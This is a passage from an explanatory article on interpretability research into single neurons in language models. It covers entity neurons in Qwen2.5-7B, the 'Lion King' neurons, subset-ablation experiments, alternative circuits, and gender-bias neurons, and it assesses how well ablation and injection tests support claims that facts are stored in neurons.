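$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 on two prompts scores 121. One with values of 2 and 20 has the same mean but scores only 13, because its values differ more between the prompts.

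Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using only two prompts per subject can make the results unstable. A neuron's two values can be close by chance. Values of 3.00 and 3.02 would give a score of 906, well above that of the neuron that responded much more strongly.

The score also doesn't compare subjects with one another. Its baseline uses the final token of each generic prompt, such as "in" from "The Eiffel Tower is located in", so a neuron that fired for every name could score well. Such a neuron would have ranked first for many subjects, but in Qwen2.5-7B the 200 subjects have 197 different top neurons.

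In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99 percent of subjects is in the first six of 28 layers, although the search covered all of them. The two exceptions are the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues also ran the search on six other models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. They again found many neurons in early layers, but outside the Qwen family the neurons were more spread out and tended to be deeper.

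### Suppressing one neuron

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B needs these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. Multiplying by 0 is zero ablation, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the neuron's usual output. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal, and used the model's answers about unfamiliar names as the baseline for no knowledge of the subject.

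Suppressing the Obama neuron (layer 2, number 10941) at −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Trump is a much better control than a random subject, because suppressing a neuron for American presidents or politicians in general should have reduced recall for both men.

Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss for the neuron's own subject without a general breakdown of the model. The pass rate was 54 percent for people and 68 percent for places.

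However, multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does more than remove the neuron. Suppose four neurons each add 1 unit to the stream in a direction that stands for Obama. Zeroing one of them leaves 3 units, which may be enough. Multiplying its activation by −3 brings the total to zero, so the model no longer recognises Obama even though the other three neurons still work normally. The test therefore shows that the model depends on the direction, but the neuron may be only one of several that write to it. To show that the neuron itself is necessary, one would need a similar loss of recognition at a multiplier of 0.

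### Switching one neuron on

The injection test measures whether the neuron can stand in for the name. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's activations at that position to their average over many subjects, which gives the model something like a generic person or place. They then set a single neuron to a value based on its activation when the real name was present.

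They ran this on the 131 subjects that had passed the suppression test, with two questions each. Even with the real name in place, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five tokens for only 109 of the 262 questions. On those 109, the results were:

| What the model received at "X" | Correct first token in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average subject only | 1.8% |
| Average subject plus another subject's neuron | 1.8% |
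| Average subject plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 subjects tested on these questions, and using the top five raised this only to 42. A second criterion required the answer to reach at least 30 percent of its normal probability and to beat both controls by a set amount. By that measure, one neuron was enough for 74 of the 131 subjects that had passed the first test, or 37 percent of the original 200.

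These figures are probably a little high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each subject, from the neuron's normal value to 200 times its normal distance from the average, and reported the best. They note that this may be optimistic. But choosing the best result can't explain most of the difference between 63.3 percent and the control's 1.8 percent. If each attempt independently had a 1.8 percent chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed about 15 percent of the time.

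The test is also more informative than copying a late neuron's activation, which may already reflect a finished computation, because this neuron is near the start of the model and nearly every later step still has to take place. A neuron that only promoted one answer word wouldn't help with two questions that have different answers. However, with 109 questions across 79 subjects, only about 30 subjects had two usable questions, so there is limited evidence that injecting one neuron restores several facts about the same subject.

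### A name, a word or an identity

If these neurons recognise people and places, they should respond however the person or place is named. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama". It also found one neuron for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and one for "Paris" written in several scripts. The Paris result is especially good evidence that the neuron doesn't just detect one string of tokens, because the name shares no letters across those scripts. But Yona and colleagues tried each kind of variation on only one subject.

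Their full list of neurons leaves it unclear whether these neurons respond to a subject or to the last word of its name. Three pairs of subjects share a top neuron: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The members of each pair are related, but their names also end in the same word, and the search covered only the last token. Rome and the Roman Republic are related too, but they have different neurons, as do "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam".

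This suggests that some of the neurons respond to a word, perhaps in any spelling or language, more than to a particular thing. But the last word of a name doesn't alone determine which neuron fires, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy passed the suppression test for the city but not for Helen. It fires steadily at the end of her name, but the model seems to depend on it less for facts about her.

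Human neurons can also respond to more than one person. The best-known example is a neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. That neuron seems to have responded to both because they are associated with each other, whereas the pairs in Qwen2.5-7B may share a neuron because of their names.

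Neither is a grandmother cell under a strict definition. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who defines such a cell as a unit that codes for one familiar thing and does not contribute directly to representing anything else. The Madrid neuron does not meet this definition because it passed the suppression test for both the city and the club.

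There also aren't enough neurons for every subject to have its own. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, while Wikipedia has millions of articles. Dedicated neurons might still exist for very common subjects, which are the ones Yona and colleagues tested. For rarer subjects, a model would presumably have to use combinations of neurons.

### Other models

The result weakens considerably outside Qwen2.5. This table uses the second injection criterion and allows up to five neurons per subject.

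| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the four models from other families, only 30 to 50 percent of the variant names led to exactly the same neuron. OLMo-7B gave the best result outside the Qwen family, but suppressing a neuron in it also affected the control subject, so the effect was less specific than in the Qwen models.

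Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 subjects, and 123 passed the suppression test. Developers made this model by training the base model further, so the result mainly shows that the neurons survive such training. Results were weaker in Qwen3-8B, the model from the 27-neuron test. The Obama and Trump comparison was noisy, and injecting the Obama neuron had little effect, but suppressing the London neuron hurt answers about London more than answers about Paris.

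Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, report a result that seems to conflict with the injection test. They audited 17 models, looking for the neurons that best distinguished concepts such as Paris and Einstein. Forcing one of these neurons to stay on made the output worse without making the model write about the concept. The model did write about the concept when they added a direction that involved many neurons.

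Selecting the best neuron also made it look more selective than it was. In one representative model, the separation between a concept and other material was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to select the neuron, but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the selected neuron did no better than neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

The two studies may both be right, because they tested neurons in different ways. Wu and colleagues tried to introduce a concept into neutral text, while Yona and colleagues activated a neuron at the position of a missing name and then asked the model about the entity. Yona and colleagues also started from an average subject, which supplied much of what a name normally adds. The audit didn't include Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-neuron effects are clearest, but its results are still a reason not to generalise from that model.

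Model families may also recall facts differently. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), early feed-forward layers contributed most at the end of the subject's name in GPT and Llama models, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models. This makes it surprising that Qwen has the clearest feed-forward neurons for individual subjects. Perhaps the neuron identifies the subject and attention does more of the later processing. The evidence for the attention effect is mixed, though, because cutting off early attention made little difference in one of the paper's tests.

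### Access or storage

Unlike a neuron that writes "basketball", a neuron for Obama is labelled by what makes it fire, and the top tokens of its output weights might be unrelated to him. It also affects many facts at once, so it is a good candidate for a point of access to the model's knowledge of Obama rather than the place where any one fact is stored. Yona and colleagues favour this interpretation and describe the neurons as controlling access to distributed circuits.

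Even without any ablation, a model may fail to produce a fact that it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in Wikipedia. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, asked with different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

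There is also a plausible mechanism by which such a neuron could give access to facts about a person. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) projected the residual stream at the last token of a subject's name onto the vocabulary in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in a late layer included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share rose gradually through the model, and early feed-forward layers were the main source of the related words. If Qwen2.5-7B works similarly, the Obama neuron fires near the start of this process, and components after it supply most of the facts.

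But a neuron could both recognise a subject and store facts about it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge whose output activates "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss" together. If that feature were a single neuron, suppressing it would remove all three facts and injecting it would restore them, just as if the neuron were only a point of access to those facts.

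A single neuron can have enough output weights, in principle, to store hundreds of facts about a person or place. A neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 output weights, which could hold about 7,000 bits at the estimated limit of 2 bits per weight. That is enough for about 700 facts if each takes 10 bits.

The shared neurons are some evidence for access. The Madrid neuron adds the same vector, at different strengths, for the city and for Atlético de Madrid. The model has to combine that vector with information from the word "Atlético" to answer a question about the club, so at least some of its information about the club must come from outside this neuron.

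Yona and colleagues also searched for a vector that, when added at Obama's name, would make the model give him a different spouse but leave six other facts unchanged, including his birthplace and vice president. Changing the neuron's activation can't target a single fact, because it strengthens or weakens the neuron's whole output vector. But the experiment doesn't show where the model stores the original fact, because the added vector could cancel part of the neuron's output or override something that a later layer would have supplied.

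A more direct test would inject the Obama neuron while holding all later feed-forward layers at that position to their values for an average subject. If the model still named Obama's spouse, those layers wouldn't be needed to supply the fact. If it failed, they would be needed, though perhaps only to make the neuron's output usable.

One could also suppress the neuron and give the model a passage that describes Obama without naming him, similar to how Calderon and colleagues use context to test for encoding. If the description also activates the neuron, one could conclude little from a wrong answer. But if the model completed the passage with "Michelle", the fact would still be available to the model without the neuron.

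## The Lion King neurons and how many of a group are needed

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 18 "Lion King" neurons, which fire for the film. They are among the roughly 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B. Given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the kingdom in the film, the intact model answers "Scar", the name of the villain. Yavuz, who started his own experiments from this example, reports that removing the 18 neurons makes the model answer "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

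The two removals differ by 3.5 nats in log-odds, nearly as much as the two removals in the Tim Duncan test. The riddle takes two steps, and in Yavuz's version the first step leads to Simba, the main character whose father Scar killed. If the 18 neurons held everything Qwen3-32B had learned about the film, the model could hardly have given Simba as its wrong answer after they were removed. They seem to matter more for getting from Simba to Scar, or for choosing between the two names.

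Yavuz notes that Goodfire's account doesn't explain why the group has 18 neurons, how the experimenters removed them, or what effect removing only some of them has.

### Readable neurons and few neurons

Cammarata's main claim is that neurons are interpretable. Many researchers had given up on them, and in 2023 an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He now treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main role and about 7 percent have two related roles. He thinks a neuron's roles often look unrelated only because each grew out of the one before. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that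 the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

Even if he is right, an answer may still depend on many neurons. A thousand neurons could each have one clear function and all contribute to "Scar". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it, but that making a model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. A neuron can also be interpretable without being specific to one fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

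Measurements on ordinary text also show that a small share of neurons can still be a large number. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen blocks, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9 percent.

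In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. That works out at roughly 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model and 290,000 in the largest, so a low percentage can still be a very large group. These figures don't contradict the Lion King result, because keeping every prediction nearly unchanged is far more demanding than getting one riddle right.

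### A circuit of about 200 neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a small number of neurons can carry a behaviour. It compares neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers turned to these features because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly.

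For each kind of unit, Arora and colleagues looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that does the work of the whole model on some task. They scored a circuit $C$ in two ways. Write $m(C)$ for the average margin when only the circuit runs normally and every other unit has its average activation, $m(\bar C)$ for the margin when only the circuit's units have their average activations, $m(M)$ for the intact model, and $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with every unit at its average. Then

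$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the margin is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.6 with only the circuit running, and 1.2 with only the circuit averaged. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so it is both sufficient and necessary.

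The task was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" higher than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers chose the units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much less sparse than learned features. Arora and colleagues found that this came largely from two choices of method, one of which was what to count as a neuron. Earlier work had used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, $F^l$, instead of the activations $m_k$. Each output coordinate is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, so a single important neuron contributes a little to thousands of coordinates. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. There is also reason to expect useful distinctions to line up with activations, because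 the layer's nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, while nothing similar singles out the output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues also had to choose how to score the units. Earlier work mostly used integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons in BERT. It can be noisy in deep models, and here it took ten backward passes (the computations that yield gradients). Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP. For a given prompt, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their current values, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales the stream. One backward pass through this simplified model gives a gradient for every neuron, and a neuron's score is its gradient times the difference in its activation between the two paired sentences. They used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

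With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were as sparse as the learned features. This result is stronger than a drop under ablation because it tests whether the neurons are sufficient as well as necessary, and it holds on new sentences. But subject-verb agreement is a rule that applies to any subject and verb, so neurons that carry it don't store a fact.

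A second task is closer to factual recall. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tracing method found 257 neurons with large enough scores on this question. The researchers hand-picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Doing this changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

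They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions about different capitals. On most questions, this was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

That switch looks a lot like the Lion King result, because in both cases the model gives the intermediate answer, "Texas" instead of "Austin" or "Simba" instead of "Scar". The neuron behind the switch in the capitals task works for most of the capitals tested, so it can't be what links Texas to Austin. Some of the 18 Lion King neurons might also help the model take a second step, whatever the subject. The capitals study doesn't show how much the other 234 neurons contribute, since the researchers chose the 23 for being readable.

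### Twelve neurons that pass every test but one

Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons in such a group are needed. He used groups of twelve so that he could measure all 4,096 subsets of each group. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

The first of his two studies used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capitals, each with two lettered options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin is the score of the right letter minus the score of the wrong one. He chose twelve neurons from layers 14 and 21 by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

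The group's results on less common tests were also good. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly. The subsets that mattered most for one wording also mattered most for others. When Yavuz zeroed the same twelve neurons on ten new questions, the margin fell by 24 percent.

As a content-matched control, he then gave the twelve neurons the activations they have on other capital questions. The margin changed by at most about 1 percent, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter.

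To see why the two results differ so much, split a neuron's activation on question $q$ into its average over similar questions and a deviation from that average:

$$m(q) = \bar m + d(q)$$

Zeroing removes both parts, while swapping in a value from a similar question changes only $d(q)$. Anything in the activation that distinguishes France from Sweden must be in $d(q)$. In this group, a typical activation had a size of 2.53 and a typical deviation was 0.12, about 5 percent as large. If the damage is proportional to the change in activation, swapping should reduce the margin by about 5 percent of 27 percent, or a little over 1 percent, which is roughly what Yavuz measured.

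Ablating this group of neurons made the model do worse, and ablating random neurons did not. But the group's neurons produce nearly the same output for every question, so they can't determine which capital the model chooses. The ablation results therefore don't show that these neurons store the answer, as such results are usually taken to show. The Tim Duncan test had no content-matched control, so it can't rule out that the 27 basketball neurons behave the same way.

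It isn't entirely clear what the twelve neurons do. A constant output directly adds the same amount to A's lead over B on every question, which should help when the answer is A and hurt when it is B. Yet neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. It presumably works through later layers, perhaps by amplifying whichever letter is ahead.

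Qwen3-0.6B may still have neurons for particular capitals. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, the model only has to produce a letter, and whatever links France to Paris may have acted at earlier positions. The effect was also weaker than in the Duncan and Lion King tests, since no subset of neurons halved a margin.

A content-matched control also detects only the differences between the questions it compares. A neuron that is active on every capital question might encode that the question is about a capital, but testing this would require swapping in values from a different kind of question, such as one about sports.

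### From Scar to Simba in three smaller models

For his second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" He tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. All three models could do nearly every step separately, but in the first wording each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Even with no neurons altered, their typical mistake was to give the halfway answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

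He kept the questions where a model answered both steps and the combined question correctly, with a margin of at least 1. For each question, he chose twelve neurons by patching, copying in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He counted the answer as flipped if the first step's answer then scored higher than the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
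|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest group that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions with two flipping groups that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

When the models wrote out their answers, 26 of the 32 began with the halfway answer. A few of these are hard to classify. For example, when asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the patched Qwen3-1.7B wrote "Liverpool, England", which begins with the halfway answer but includes the right one.

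Patching adds a signal as well as removing one. At the median, it lowered the correct answer's score by 3.7 and raised the halfway answer's by 4.1. Yavuz also chose a separate group of neurons by zeroing, and zeroing that group lowered the correct answer's score by 5.4 but raised the halfway answer's by only 2.7. When he asked Qwen3-1.7B where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, patching made the model write about Leonardo da Vinci, while zeroing made it answer "France".

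The content-matched control gave a different result than in the first study. Activations from a different two-step question lowered the median margin by 85 to 92 percent, depending on the model, so these neurons carry something that varies between questions. Activations from the matching first step lowered it by 152 to 189 percent. Around half of the effect therefore seems to be general disruption that needs no information about Simba. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for the mismatched activations in Qwen3-1.7B runs from 2 to 140 percent.

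The groups were also fairly specific to their questions. When Yavuz patched the neurons chosen for one question on another, using that other question's own first step, the median margin fell by only 9 to 18 percent. On rewordings of the original question, the order of the subsets by effect stayed almost exactly the same, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

This is better evidence of specificity than the first study gave, but the comparison questions were about different subjects, so the Lion King neurons might be specific to Scar, to Simba or to the film as a whole. Asking "Who is Mufasa's brother?" would help narrow this down, because it has the same answer but doesn't involve Simba.

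### How large a lead the group has to overcome

Flipping an answer rarely required the full group of twelve neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest group that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. For eight of the 28 answers that flipped, patching one neuron was enough. The effect mostly grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, without a jump when a particular combination was complete.

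Two separate groups seemed easier to find when the model's original lead was small. He found them for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen3-1.7B results, so the exact split means little.

Simple addition of the neurons' effects would produce this pattern, though. Suppose patching any one of twelve neurons lowers the lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the twelve can be split into three separate groups that each flip it. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two members. When effects add up, two separate groups can each flip the answer only if their combined effect is more than twice the original lead. In the three models, the effects added up approximately, though a group's effect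 was slightly smaller than the sum of its members' effects.

The same neurons can look like a unique group on one question and an arbitrary choice on another because the model is less certain of the second answer. In the Goodfire example, "Scar" still had a probability of 0.91 with random neurons removed. If "Simba" had a probability above about 0.017, the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" was below 4, and separate groups were common in that range in the smaller models. It is unknown whether that range applies to a model with 32 billion weights.

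The model seems to need contributions from both groups to answer "Scar". When Yavuz patched the first group, the model got the answer wrong even though the second group still had its normal activations. Patching also adds a push towards "Simba", however, which the second group has to overcome. If the two groups were copies of the answer, removing either one should do little, as with the degenerate knowledge neurons in GPT-2.

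The study is small. It used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights and about ten questions per model. Yavuz drew only one random group per question, so the control doesn't show how much random groups vary. He also chose the twelve neurons by their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. He could find alternative groups only within those twelve, but Qwen3-1.7B has about 172,000 neurons, so some of the answers that seemed to depend on overlapping groups may have separate groups elsewhere in the model.

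### Many circuits for one behaviour

Testing whether several groups can each produce an answer requires keeping one group at a time and removing everything else. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* did this for every possible sub-network in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logic function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. 85 of its sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways that fitted their activations.

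In a larger series of experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of such explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. These counts probably overstate the disagreement, because a sub-network with one extra harmless connection counts as a different explanation. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. But the paper also reports 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to logic functions.

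Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. The team includes Niu, whose earlier paper criticised the idea of knowledge neurons. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John". The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, not of neurons. The team switched connections on and off to find a small set that could do the task with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

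The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 connections. Both always chose the right name, but they shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random selections of the same sizes. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for the task, all normally active. They distinguish this from self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate after an ablation. They have good evidence that GPT-2 has several working circuits, but their claim that it uses all of them may be too strong. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, no better than guessing, even though more than 90 percent of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second works only when the rest of the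 model is ablated. Choosing which of 32,500 connections to keep is also a kind of training, and it could assemble a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses in other ways.

They also found a chain of three connections, running from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one late attention head to the output. On its own, this chain chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. In the intact model, cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant.

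When Chen and colleagues barred all three connections from the search, they found no good circuit for the task as a whole. With the connections still barred, they did find good circuits when they split the task in two, separating sentences that mention Mary before John from sentences that mention John before Mary. A component can therefore be necessary for a broad task even if each part of the task can be done without it.

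The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, such alternatives must exist, essentially because there are so many possible combinations. For example, 40 neurons have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If every subset contributes between 0 and 40 points to the margin, sorting the contributions into bins 0.001 points wide puts more than 27 million subsets in at least one bin, and a test that measures only the margin can't distinguish them.

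A more demanding test can narrow the range of possible explanations. Using a method called Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent when a circuit only had to favour the right name, and by 34 percent when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found fewer explanations per network when the network had to learn up to four logic functions at once. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing an explanation may therefore come from tests that are too easy to pass.

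### Claims about the 18 neurons

The Goodfire result is evidence that Qwen3-32B needs the 18 neurons, as a group, to answer this riddle reliably, but not that it needs each of them. In the smaller models, a third to two-thirds of the group was enough to flip the Lion King answer. One could sample subsets of each size from the 18 neurons and record how often the answer changes, without testing all 262,144 subsets.

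If removing the 18 neurons makes the answer disappear, the model's remaining neurons, working as they normally do, can't produce it. Any other group that can produce the answer within the normal model must therefore include at least one of the 18. The same holds for the 27 basketball neurons. But perhaps only two or three neurons in each group matter in this way, and neurons outside the group could replace the rest. The reasoning also assumes that removing more neurons wouldn't bring the answer back, but it might, since some neurons make the correct answer less likely.

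*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it isn't the only one. For example, stopping Qwen3-32B from answering "Scar" requires only one group of neurons that works, but anyone who claims that the fact is stored in those 18 neurons has to explain why it isn't equally stored in any other group that passes the same tests.

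Yavuz recommends that such experiments report the original margin, the sizes of the subsets that change the answer, and both a random and a content-matched control. Two content-matched controls would be useful for the 18 neurons, one using activations from a riddle about another film and one using activations from a different question about *The Lion King*. If the model still answered "Scar" after both swaps, the neurons would resemble the twelve in Qwen3-0.6B, which are necessary but carry nothing specific to the question. If it still answered "Scar" only after the swap within the film, they would carry information about the film but not about the answer. If it did so after neither swap, they would carry something about this particular riddle, as neurons that store the fact should at minimum.

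## What else changes when neurons are removed

Content-matched controls can show whether a group of neurons carries anything specific to one question, but not what the model loses besides the answer or whether later layers make up for part of the loss. Someone who records only accuracy on the target question will miss both effects.

### Gender neurons

Removing neurons could be a practical way to reduce bias. If a few neurons make a model continue "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", zeroing them might remove the stereotype without retraining. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether this also damages factual gender, where the pronoun follows from the word's meaning, as "she" does from "sister".

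They scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B with integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons in BERT. For this they used only stereotyped prompts that ask for a gender, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is?" They then zeroed the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons and compared the probabilities of three continuations: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

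| Prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual | 0 | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Zeroing 50 random neurons changed none of these figures by more than 0.02 points.

Removing the neurons weakened the factual answers as well as the stereotyped ones. On the stereotyped prompts, the model now often prefers "person" to "female", which is the desired result. On the factual prompts, the intact model always preferred the right gender, but after the removal it failed to do so on about one in ten. The stereotyped answers lost more probability (20.6 percentage points against 11.6), but the factual answers started closer to certainty. In log-odds, the losses are about 0.9 nats for the stereotyped prompts and 1.0 for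 the factual ones. This conversion is crude because it uses average probabilities, but it gives no sign that the neurons mattered more for the stereotypes that Veloso and Schütze used to find them.

Some neurons appeared only in the stereotype search. Zeroing the top 50 of these raised the probability of the stereotyped answer by 0.3 points and didn't change the model's preference on any prompt. The neurons that mattered for stereotypes were mostly ones the model also relied on for factual gender.

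When Veloso and Schütze zeroed five neurons in OLMo-7B, they also damaged the model's grammar. After "The nurse is nice, isn't", the next word should be a pronoun. Across prompts like this, the total number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next tokens fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. At least some of the five neurons therefore supported pronouns in general, not only the choice between "he" and "she".

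Their rule for readable neurons may hide this kind of overlap. They call a neuron interpretable if its ten highest or ten lowest projected tokens include a word from a list of pronouns, names and gendered nouns. Including the lowest tokens makes sense, because a neuron with a negative activation raises those. For example, one OLMo-7B neuron has "she", "her" and "woman" at the bottom of its list. But another raises "him", "them" and "her" and lowers "he" and "she", so it separates objects from subjects, not men from women. None of the five example neurons from Llama-3.1-8B has masculine words at one end and feminine words at the other. One matching word in twenty is weak evidence about what a neuron does. (Veloso and Schütze chose which neurons to zero by score, not by readability, so their test doesn't show whether readable neurons do more or less harm elsewhere.)

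StereoSet, a common bias benchmark, would not have revealed the damage. It measures how often a model chooses stereotyped completions over others, and doesn't test factual gender. Zeroing the 50 neurons lowered the stereotyped completion's probability from 65.3 to 62.6 percent, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

### Two neurons that affect everything

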